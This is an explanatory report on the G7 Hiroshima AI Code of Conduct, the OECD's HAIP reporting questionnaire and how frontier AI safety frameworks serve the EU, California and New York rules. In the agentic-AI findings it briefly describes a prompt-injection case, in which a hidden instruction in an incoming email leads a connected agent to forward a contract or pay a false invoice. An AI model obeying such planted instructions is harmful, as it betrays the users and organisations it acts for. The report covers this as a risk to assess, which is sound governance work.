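# The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct, OECD reporting, and whether frontier AI safety rules should align across countries

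## What the Hiroshima Code asks for and how OECD reporting came about

In May 2023 the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The initiative's main text for companies is the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems ("the Code"), a list of 11 voluntary actions dated 30 October 2023. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, has run a questionnaire through which organisations publish how they apply the Code. The questionnaire is called the reporting framework, and each organisation's published answers are called a HAIP report.

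Some developers also write their own rules in a frontier safety framework, which sets out the severe risks they test their strongest models for and the safeguards that apply at each level of capability. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the framework might require the company to filter out requests for such help and protect the model better against theft before selling it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the action plan of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), a group of governments that support the process, Anthropic uses the OECD's framework to report on how it implements this policy.

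A company usually trains a model once and sells access to it in many countries, while each government makes rules for its own territory. The same model, with the same test results, can therefore fall under both the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and its developer may also have made voluntary promises to the G7. The chair of a G7 ministers' meeting on 20 October 2026 recognised that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and effects, according to the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

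### From the Hiroshima summit to the Code

The G7 was working on how national AI rules relate to each other before it had a code. Its digital ministers issued an action plan on 30 April 2023 for making tools for trustworthy AI work across borders, and the leaders adopted it at their Hiroshima summit on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 declaration including Action Plan for promoting global interoperability*. There, the leaders also told ministers to set up the Hiroshima process through a working group. Its task was to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of that year, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another international body, according to the communiqué excerpt in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023).

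On 7 September the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) published a first list of ten possible principles for developers. The Code kept most of them with small changes. For example, it added a reference to reporting incidents to the item on information sharing. In September the ministers had said only that they would continue to consider training data, personal data and intellectual property, but the Code included an eleventh item on these subjects. It also softened the item on technical standards, from "alignment with" recognised standards to their adoption "where appropriate".

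The finished text followed less than eight weeks later. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed the Code and called on developers to commit to applying it. The same day, they welcomed the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, a companion document with the same 11 headings but less detail under most of them. On 1 December the ministers of the G7 (2023) put both documents into a Comprehensive Policy Framework. They also added a twelfth principle, on trustworthy and responsible use, and extended the principles to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, while the Code remained a document for developers.

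### The 11 actions

Actions 1 and 2 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* deal with finding and reducing risks before and after release. Under action 1, developers should test their systems at several points in the life cycle, especially before putting them on the market. They should combine their own tests with independent external ones, and use methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. They should also keep records of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can later trace what happened. Under action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release. The G7 suggests bounties and prizes for outsiders who find weaknesses and disclose them responsibly.

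Action 1 also lists the risks that testing should cover, and this list is the part of the Code closest to a frontier safety framework. It begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as the ways AI could "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" seeking weapons. Next are offensive cyber capabilities, with a note that these can also be useful in defence. The list also includes models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models", risks involving physical systems and critical infrastructure, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The societal risks include "harmful bias and discrimination", breaches of privacy law, and disinformation and other threats to democratic values. The duty is light, because developers only "commit to devote attention" to these risks, "as appropriate".

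Actions 3, 4 and 5 are about disclosure. Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of their safety evaluations, the system's limitations and the results of red-teaming. Under action 4, they should share information with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers, including on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, without giving up intellectual property. Under action 5, they should publish their policies on governance and risk management. A company with a frontier safety framework would naturally cite it here, but the action also covers privacy policies and staff training.

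Action 6 covers security, including the security of model weights, the numerical values that a model acquires in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, so the action asks developers to limit access to them and guard against insiders as well as outside attackers. Action 7 asks for watermarks or similar techniques, "where technically feasible", so that users can recognise AI-generated content. Action 11 covers the quality of training data, personal data and intellectual property, including copyright. The Code is weaker here than its companion document, the Guiding Principles, which call for appropriate transparency about training datasets. The Code only lists transparency among the measures a developer could take.

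The remaining actions concern work beyond any single product. Developers should prioritize research on reducing risks (action 8) and systems that address problems such as climate change, global health and education (action 9). They should also help develop international technical standards, including standards for testing methods and public reporting, and use them where appropriate (action 10). Action 10 may matter more than its modest wording suggests for a company under several sets of rules, because two governments can more easily use the same test result if they already agree on how to run the test.

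The Code lacks several things one would expect in a regulation. It sets no capability level at which a given safeguard becomes necessary or a release has to stop, and no measure of size or computing power to determine which systems count as "advanced". Under the Code, developers should not build or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the G7 gave no way to tell when a risk is substantial. The Code also sets no interval at which documentation should be "regularly updated" and no deadline for developers to share incidents they learn of. It recommends external testing and internal self-assessment, but it names no body to verify what companies do and carries no penalties.

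Because of these gaps, readers can learn only so much from a company's statement that it follows the Code. Two developers could both test for biological risks and truthfully say they had carried out action 1, even if one held back its model at the first worrying result and the other released its model with a warning. To learn what level of risk a company will accept, a reader has to consult the company's own safety framework, if it has one.

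### Room for different national rules

Two sentences near the start of the Code concern governments, and much of the later argument about aligning rules depends on them. One allows jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions. The ministers had said in September 2023 that such approaches could be laws, voluntary commitments, other instruments, or a combination. The Code therefore allows a government either to make the 11 actions binding law or to leave them voluntary.

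In the other sentence, the G7 asks organisations to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". This presents the Code as an interim measure. The G7 set no end date and did not say whether the more lasting rules should resemble one another. Companies cannot read the Code as a promise that voluntary action will always be enough or that future laws will match.

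Three terms describe the different ways governments can make their rules fit together. Suppose countries A and B both worry that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Country A requires the developer to publish a summary of its tests before release, while country B requires the developer to send the full results to a regulator within 30 days after release.

- **Interoperability** means that rules remain different but are built so that the same evidence or documents can serve under several of them. A and B agree on how to run and record the test. The developer runs it once, then publishes a summary in A and files the full record in B.
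- **Harmonisation** means making the requirements themselves the same across jurisdictions. A and B both adopt one rule, say a published summary before release, and B drops its 30-day filing.
- **Mutual recognition** means that one jurisdiction accepts compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own. B keeps its rule, but a developer that has published its summary in A need not file anything in B. A in turn accepts B's filing in place of a summary.

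With interoperability, the developer avoids a second test but still has two duties to meet, on two timetables. Harmonisation makes the duties and timetables the same, but at least one country has to give up a rule it had chosen. Under mutual recognition, both countries keep their rules, but B's regulator may never see the full results and has to trust that A's rule is good enough and that A enforces it.

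The G7 has mostly spoken of interoperability. Japan's Cabinet Office summarises the April 2023 plan as being about interoperability between governance frameworks that may differ among members, and the G7 ministers repeated the idea that December. The Code contains no provision for mutual recognition. In May 2026 the ministers used a vaguer word, "coherence", which could describe any of the three arrangements. They called the reporting framework a platform for advancing coherence across approaches to assessing, reporting and mitigating AI risk.

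### The Friends Group

Support for the process extends well beyond the G7. At an OECD ministerial meeting in May 2024, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the "spirit" of the process. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* put the initial membership at more than 49 countries and regions. Kenya, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam were among the governments that joined later in 2024, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By August 2026 the ministry's list had grown to 69 countries and the European Union, as 春夏冬 reported. A parallel Partners' Community of companies, international organisations and civil society groups had 52 members in October 2026.

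Joining the group does not oblige a government to pass a law or to make its companies report. The group's March 2026 action plan consists of projects that members and partners volunteer to lead, mostly workshops, training and exchanges of experience. In one project, Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory School, are leading a study of interoperability between the Hiroshima process and participants' own governance frameworks. Singapore and Japan also plan to compare the Code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Such a comparison can show where two texts overlap, but it does not make a document written for one acceptable under the other. 春夏冬 also points out that adding members to the group does not by itself produce more reports.

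### From the Code to public reports

The Code did not provide for a verifier, but in it the G7 promised to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable. Italy made this one of the priorities of its 2024 G7 presidency. In the Trento declaration of 15 March 2024, whose third annex is the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, ministers called for ways to monitor how organisations apply the Code. The mandate covered only organisations that would commit to the Code "on a voluntary basis", according to the annex as quoted on *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society organisation. This monitoring meant collecting accounts from willing companies, and the G7 gave the OECD no inspection powers.

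The OECD drafted a questionnaire with G7 governments and outside experts, then piloted it. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) dates the pilot from 9 July to 6 September 2024, though a joint statement by G7 ministers that October gives 19 July as the start. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part: Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the UK and the US. None came from France or Italy, although Italy held the G7 presidency. The participants included developers of advanced AI systems, start-ups, research institutes, and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing.

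After the pilot, the OECD planned to compare the draft with other AI reporting schemes to avoid duplication and, where possible, shorten the text. It also planned an online form and a brand to identify participating organisations. The G7 finished its discussions in December 2024, and the OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. The OECD's *How the G7’s new AI reporting framework could shape the future* lists thirteen companies that had pledged to report. Seven were Japanese, and the other six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The OECD asked for first reports by 15 April and published 19 reports that month. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* says the OECD lists participants under the Hiroshima brand but has stressed that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

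Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) wanted to bring in more kinds of participants, especially small and medium-sized firms. The new version distinguishes between model developers, companies that build applications on models, and companies that only deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. The OECD also updated the questions for newer technology such as agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

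More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. The OECD's launch list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School. It did not include Anthropic or Google, which had both pledged in 2025. The wider membership serves the OECD's aim of spreading good practice, but a regulator cannot learn from a transport operator's report how a frontier developer tests for biological or cyber risks. By 2 October 2026, 春夏冬 reported, 31 organisations had published answers under version 2.0.

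## Writing and judging a report to the OECD

An organisation can file a HAIP report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD, belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, or has adhered to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. China appears to meet none of these conditions, so developers based there, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, cannot file, and the OECD has published no report from a Chinese organisation. The conditions leave open whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in an eligible country could file.

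The filer completes an online form and can save a draft. The OECD also offers a Word copy so that legal, security and research staff can prepare answers together. For the 2026 pilot, the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimated that the work would take three to four hours, depending on how easily staff can find the information. A company that has never written down how it tests models or handles incidents will need much longer. The OECD accepts reports at any time. It will use those that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis, according to its *Inside AI risk management* (2026).

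### From open questions to tick-boxes

Both versions of the questionnaire have seven themes, which together cover the Code's 11 actions:

1. finding and assessing risks
2. reducing those risks and keeping systems secure
3. publishing information about advanced systems
4. internal governance and the handling of incidents
5. content provenance, meaning ways to show where content came from and whether AI made it
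6. research and spending on safety
7. benefits to society, such as education projects

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (version 1) had 39 questions. Filers answered 38 in their own words. The other was a yes-or-no question about whether they use incident reports to identify risks. Some of the open questions combined several questions. One covered risk metrics and their caveats, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, and rewards for people who disclose them, so a company could write at length about its rewards, say nothing about metrics, and still appear to have answered.

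The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups. Most begin with tick-boxes or a yes/no choice, followed by space for an explanation. Under question 2, for instance, filers tick the methods they use to find risks, such as internal red-teaming, independent red-teaming or public benchmarks, and state whether a national AI safety institute took part. They then describe how they decide to release a model or system: who has the authority, what evidence that person needs, and which safeguards must be in place. The description of release decisions is one of the most useful additions for a reader interested in frontier safety. In version 1, the OECD asked how companies test whether a system is fit to leave development, but not who makes the decision.

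Filers now also state whether they are a model developer, an application developer or a deployer, and they can tick more than one role. The OECD marks which roles it recommends each question for, but it still recommends 22 of the 31 questions to deployers. Only the question on sources of training data is meant for model developers alone.

Version 2.0 added the first questions about AI agents. Filers say whether they build or deploy agents and which controls they apply, such as limits on the tools an agent can use, human approval for sensitive actions, or logs of what it did. A company can admit to a gap by ticking "Not currently implemented". Other questions cover risks from several agents interacting, ways to interrupt an agent mid-task, and whether users learn that a system is acting on their behalf, such as when it makes a purchase.

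### What the OECD checks

OECD staff check that the filer is based in an eligible country, has answered all the questions, and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the practices are good. The filer attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge, and staff may ask for supporting material, which the OECD does not publish.

The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* also require a new report at least every 12 months. The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list of participants for missing that deadline, giving information the organisation did not believe to be accurate, or acting out of line with its report. This last ground gives a HAIP report a little force, but the OECD does not look for such breaches itself, so someone else would have to find one and bring it forward.

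The OECD says on its page of published reports that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". A company therefore cannot use its HAIP report as proof that it meets the EU's rules, even where the two overlap.

### Choices for the filer

The OECD's questions are about "your organization", and the filer has to decide what that covers. The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS and its subsidiary TELUS Digital filed separate reports in 2025, but only TELUS had filed under version 2.0 by the end of November 2026. A large group that files a single report has to describe practices that may differ between divisions.

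A developer also has to decide whether to describe the company's general process or what it did for a particular model. A general description stays accurate for longer, but it doesn't show whether the company followed the process for its latest release. Test results for one model are easier to check but go out of date quickly. It is probably best to describe the company-wide process and illustrate it with a dated example from a named model.

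The filer must also decide whether to answer in full or link to documents it has already published. Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite choices in April 2025, as their answers to the first question show. The OECD asked how each organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks".

In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer is one sentence that refers the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. All but three of the report's 39 answers point to another document or page. In one of those three, on training, Anthropic wrote that all staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy when they join.

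OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has a long answer to the same question. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model with a "Critical" score needs them before further development. The answer then lists eight areas of risk, including privacy, bias, and help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. A reader learns that some test results should stop a release or even further development. But the answer does not define "High" or explain what makes safeguards sufficient, so the reader still has to consult the framework.

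Links let the company maintain one text instead of several that may become inconsistent, and the linked page may be more detailed than anything it would write for the OECD. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, for example, lists which pledges a given practice relates to, including the Code and the commitments that AI developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit. But the company can change the page later. Someone who follows a link in the April 2025 report today may find text written long afterwards, and the OECD's copy will not show what the company said at the time. A filer can avoid this by giving a short answer that makes sense without the link and linking to a dated version of the full document.

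Both companies filed again under version 2.0, and the OECD published the new reports on 2 October 2026. The question they had answered so differently now has two parts. In the first, filers tick boxes to show how they classify risks, and one box is for companies that require extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. In the second, filers explain in their own words how they set thresholds for severe risks, or how they make such decisions without formal thresholds. A filer can still answer the second part with only a link, but the boxes guarantee some comparable information from every filer.

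### What reviewers found in the 2025 reports

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed 24 of the reports for the think tank Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society organisation. They also held interviews and ran a survey that drew 110 responses. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and contained few metrics, and companies did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. The reviewers also found the purpose of the exercise unclear and the verification weak.

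The OECD's own analysis was more favourable. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) drew on 20 of that year's 25 reports, because the other five came in later. The OECD said that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, in a press release that the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY) reposted as *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. The two reviews are compatible, because a company can describe an advanced testing method without giving any test results. But the OECD's paper is weak evidence that the methods work, since the companies volunteered and wrote the answers themselves, and the OECD did not check them.

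Version 2.0 fixes only some of what Bogen and colleagues criticised. Nearly every question now has a field for tools and metrics, but a filer can name a benchmark there without giving a score. Version 2.0 distinguishes plans from practice in only a few places, such as the follow-up on telling users they are dealing with an AI, where filers can say that a measure is "planned" or "in testing". Elsewhere, a careful filer has to make the distinction unprompted.

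### Comparing reports without ranking them

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, and the interviewees objected to any ranking of the reports. The OECD blog post *The HAIP reporting framework* summarises the interviews and a June 2025 meeting in Tokyo. The objection has some merit. A telecommunications company that builds a customer-service tool has no reason to test whether the tool could help someone make a nerve agent, and it should not rank lower for skipping that test. A ranking could also discourage candour if a company that admits to a missing safeguard ends up below one that keeps quiet.

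Yet comparison is one of the main reasons to use a common questionnaire. In its launch announcement for version 2.0, the OECD (2026) promised "comparable information" on AI practices. Without comparable information, a customer or regulator can only read each report on its own. The filers' objection also applies much less to comparing similar companies on a single point, such as whether Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have independent experts test for biological risks before release, because no one has to combine the answers into a score. Version 2.0 makes such comparisons easier, but it also makes crude rankings easier, because anyone can now count ticks, which would favour companies that do many things badly over those that do a few things well.

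*Unmitigated?*, a November 2026 paper from the research group MIT FutureTech, acknowledges that version 2.0 is an improvement but objects that the OECD still does not ask which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore complete the form without naming any risk. The paper proposes that companies report against a fixed set of controls and state which risk each control addresses. It points to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, which has 72 subcategories of practices.

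The wording of version 2.0 largely supports this objection. A single box for capability thresholds covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks as well as dangerous autonomy, so a company with a threshold only for cyberattacks ticks the same box as a company with thresholds for all of them. Filers list their risk-management tools by stage of development, not by risk. The follow-up on thresholds comes closest to what the paper recommends. It says that filers "may" give examples of intolerable risks and explain how their safeguards increase with capability, but it does not require them to.

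Asking every filer to match risks with safeguards would add work for the small firms that the OECD wants to attract. Some of the detail could also help attackers. The OECD could limit both problems by asking only model developers, whom the form now identifies, and by requesting the type of safeguard but not its technical settings.

### Findings on AI agents

The first detailed results from version 2.0 concern agents. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi analysed the 31 reports submitted between June and September. They found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they address agents when managing risk over a system's life.

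Only eight of the 26 described assessing risk across the whole system, including the model, the tools it can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to. A model might reliably refuse to reveal personal data in a chat window, but if a company connects it to staff email and a payment system, a hidden instruction in an incoming message might still lead it to forward a contract or pay a false invoice. Tests of the model alone would miss this. One of the eight, a company with fewer than ten employees, checks each AI tool for "what it could do without human action", so the approach does not require a large safety team.

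The figure of eight may be too low, because version 2.0 has no box for whole-system assessment and some companies may do such assessments without mentioning them. The 20 could be too high, because it counts ticked boxes, and ticking a box takes little effort. Neither figure describes the whole industry, because only volunteers filed reports.

### Pledges and reports

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports under version 2.0, the 31 in the analysis and four more in November. Ten came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no filers the year before. Eight came from Japan, seven from the United States and four from Canada. No organisation based in the United Kingdom or Italy, both G7 members, filed in either year.

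The number of reports makes the response to the OECD's pledge drive look better than it was, because 14 of them came from organisations that were not on the pledge list, among them Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT. The OECD's launch list from May names 55 organisations, and 20 of them had published a report by the end of November. Google probably belongs in both counts. The pledge list has an empty cell where its name would fall alphabetically, and the list of reports has one unnamed American entry in each year. The 2025 entry is Google's, since the OECD named the company among that year's filers and no other entry fits, and the 2026 entry is very likely Google's too. With Google included, 21 of 56 pledgers, or 38 per cent, had published a report.

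The OECD encouraged pledgers to file by 1 September 2026, but an organisation that missed this date has not necessarily broken its pledge. The date was only the cut-off for inclusion in the OECD's analysis, and the OECD later set another for January 2027. The requirement to report every year is stricter. By the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 reports from 2025 were more than a year old and had no successor from the same organisation. The nine filers include Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli model developer AI21.

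| Developer | Report in 2025 | Pledge for version 2.0 | Version 2.0 report by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Very likely |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Meta and xAI are the most important developers that could file a report but haven't. No Chinese developers have filed either, so the reports cover only some of the companies whose models could pose severe risks. A government that relied on the reports would know least about the companies that chose not to file.

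### Telling a substantive answer from an empty one

A reader can test any answer about safety with five questions:

- Does the company name a specific risk, such as help with making a pathogen?
- Does it say what it did, to which model and when, and keep this apart from its plans?
- Does it give a result as well as the amount of effort?
- Does it say what result would delay or stop a release, and who would decide?
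- Can an outsider check the answer, for example in a dated document or with a named external tester?

OpenAI's 2025 answer on red-teaming shows why it helps to separate effort from results. The company wrote that before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. This is much better than a general statement that OpenAI takes testing seriously, because it names a model and gives facts that someone could check. But all the numbers describe effort. To learn what the testers found, a reader has to follow the link to the system card, OpenAI's technical document about the model.

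A company could pass the whole test in a few sentences. It might write that in March two named outside laboratories tried 200 times to get usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus from its new model, and succeeded three times. It might then say that it added a filter, and that the laboratories repeated their attempts and failed every time. It could add that its chief safety officer, who could have blocked the release, approved it on a stated date, and that the laboratories' summary is online. None of this would reveal how to get around the filter.

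## Using one safety framework under several sets of rules

A developer that tests whether its new model could help a novice make a pathogen would like to do the work only once. It may want to cite the same evidence in several reports, give the same document to several authorities, or have a filing in one place count as compliance in another. Evidence is the easiest to reuse. Documents are harder to reuse because authorities want different amounts of detail, and some of them read the documents in confidence. Compliance with one set of rules almost never counts as compliance with another.

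### What each set of rules requires

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Providers can show that they meet their duties by signing the EU Code of Practice or in some other way. Only the Code's safety and security chapter is specific to these models. Its chairs assumed while drafting that about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. The duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later, under the timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

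California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would probably fall under the EU rules but not under SB 53. Of the developers SB 53 covers, only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must publish a frontier safety framework. A start-up with revenue of $200 million and a model above California's threshold would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but would not have to publish a framework.

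New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same two thresholds. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The amendment brought the act closer to SB 53, partly by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of California's definitions almost word for word. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers are still preparing for it.

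| | Hiroshima Code and HAIP report | EU Code of Practice (safety and security) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary to sign, but the AI Act's duties bind | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Who it covers | Organisations that choose to take part | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
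| What they write | Answers to the OECD's questions | A framework, and a Model Report for each model | A framework, a transparency report for each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
| Who reads it | The public | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | The public; California's Office of Emergency Services receives the internal-use summaries | The public; an office in New York's Department of Financial Services receives the summaries and the statement |
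| Public or not | Public | Full texts confidential, with public summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework and transparency report public, with redactions | As in California |
| Penalty for a breach | Possible removal from the OECD's list | Commission action under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

The penalties differ more than the table shows. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 allows the Commission to fine these providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information or access to a model, or order a recall. But a signatory that departs from the EU Code of Practice has not necessarily broken the AI Act, because it may meet its legal duties in another way. In California and New York, a large developer breaks the law if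 it fails to follow its own published framework.

### Reusing the same evidence

The EU Code of Practice and the California and New York laws all require a framework to describe the levels of capability or risk the company watches for, the safeguards it applies, and who is responsible for managing the risk. The company can therefore report the results of one pathogen test in its EU Model Report and summarize them in its transparency reports for both states. It can also mention the test in its HAIP report.

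In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the OECD's questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU Code of Practice. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), published on the OECD's blog, reports that 80 per cent of the questions cover subjects that are also in the EU rules. Of those questions, 58 per cent align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, which is about 46 per cent of all questions. Another 34 per cent share a subject with the EU rules but don't align well, and 20 per cent have no EU counterpart.

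A company with a complete EU file therefore has a good start on its HAIP report, but it still has to write much of it from scratch. Even 46 per cent may overstate the saving, because it includes partial matches that the company would have to add to or rewrite.

The percentages in CeSIA's mapping are shares of the OECD's questions, so they don't measure how much of an EU file a HAIP report would supply. The EU requirements go much further. For example, the OECD asks filers how they set thresholds for severe risks, which a company can answer in a paragraph. A signatory of the EU Code of Practice must also justify its thresholds and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. It must then give the AI Office a report on each model, including any available reports from outside evaluators.

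Confidentiality also limits reuse. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require, while anyone can read a HAIP report. A full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards may help a regulator judge the risk, but it could also help an attacker. The company can use the same test in both reports, but it has to remove such details from the HAIP report before publishing it.

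### Reusing the same document

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is one attempt to write a single document for two jurisdictions. It is the framework that SB 53 requires in California, but in the EU it is only the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office unredacted access to the full framework within five business days of approving it.

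OpenAI's public document sets out three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control over a model. But it does not state which tiers OpenAI's current models have reached or when the company expects to reach the next ones. The EU Code of Practice requires these forecasts, so OpenAI has to give them to the AI Office separately.

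Serving two jurisdictions also affects what the document covers. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to mean both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks. The document includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must assess this risk, but it is not among California's catastrophic risks. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it.

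Combining definitions from several laws can make them less precise. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's definition mentions more than 50 "fatalities" and leaves out injuries. An attack that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody could meet California's definition but not OpenAI's wording. The introduction to OpenAI's document says it covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them, so the difference may just be loose drafting. Even so, a company that writes one definition for several laws should check it against each of them.

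OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework alongside the new document, and its announcement describes the framework as what "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says the framework can go beyond the law, may define catastrophic risk differently from the law, and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. Anthropic did something similar in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

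The state laws give companies another reason to keep their legal framework separate from their voluntary policy. If a large developer publishes an ambitious promise in its legal framework and then breaks it, California can seek a penalty. The same promise in a voluntary policy carries less legal risk. Readers can therefore use the legal framework to find out what a company must do, but they need both documents to learn what it intends to do.

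OpenAI also divides legal responsibility by jurisdiction. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the EU Code of Practice. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Even when the document is shared, someone in each jurisdiction must still approve it and answer the regulator's questions.

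New York will probably require less new writing. A framework under the RAISE Act must cover the same ten subjects as one under SB 53, from capability thresholds to the security of model weights. The main difference is that New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, one of the act's sponsors lists this among the protections that go beyond California's. A company could write one framework to New York's standard and use it in both states, although New York's new office may later add reporting requirements.

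Reports on individual models are harder to reuse across jurisdictions. California and New York both let a developer publish the required information in a system card, so one public document can serve both states. OpenAI treats its EU Model Report and its California transparency report as the same type of document, but the EU version has to contain much more, such as a justification for accepting the remaining risks. A developer would probably write the full EU report first and then cut it down for publication.

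### Whether one filing counts elsewhere

According to the OECD's disclaimer, a HAIP report does not count under any of the three other regimes. The European Commission says that even following its own Code of Practice "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act.

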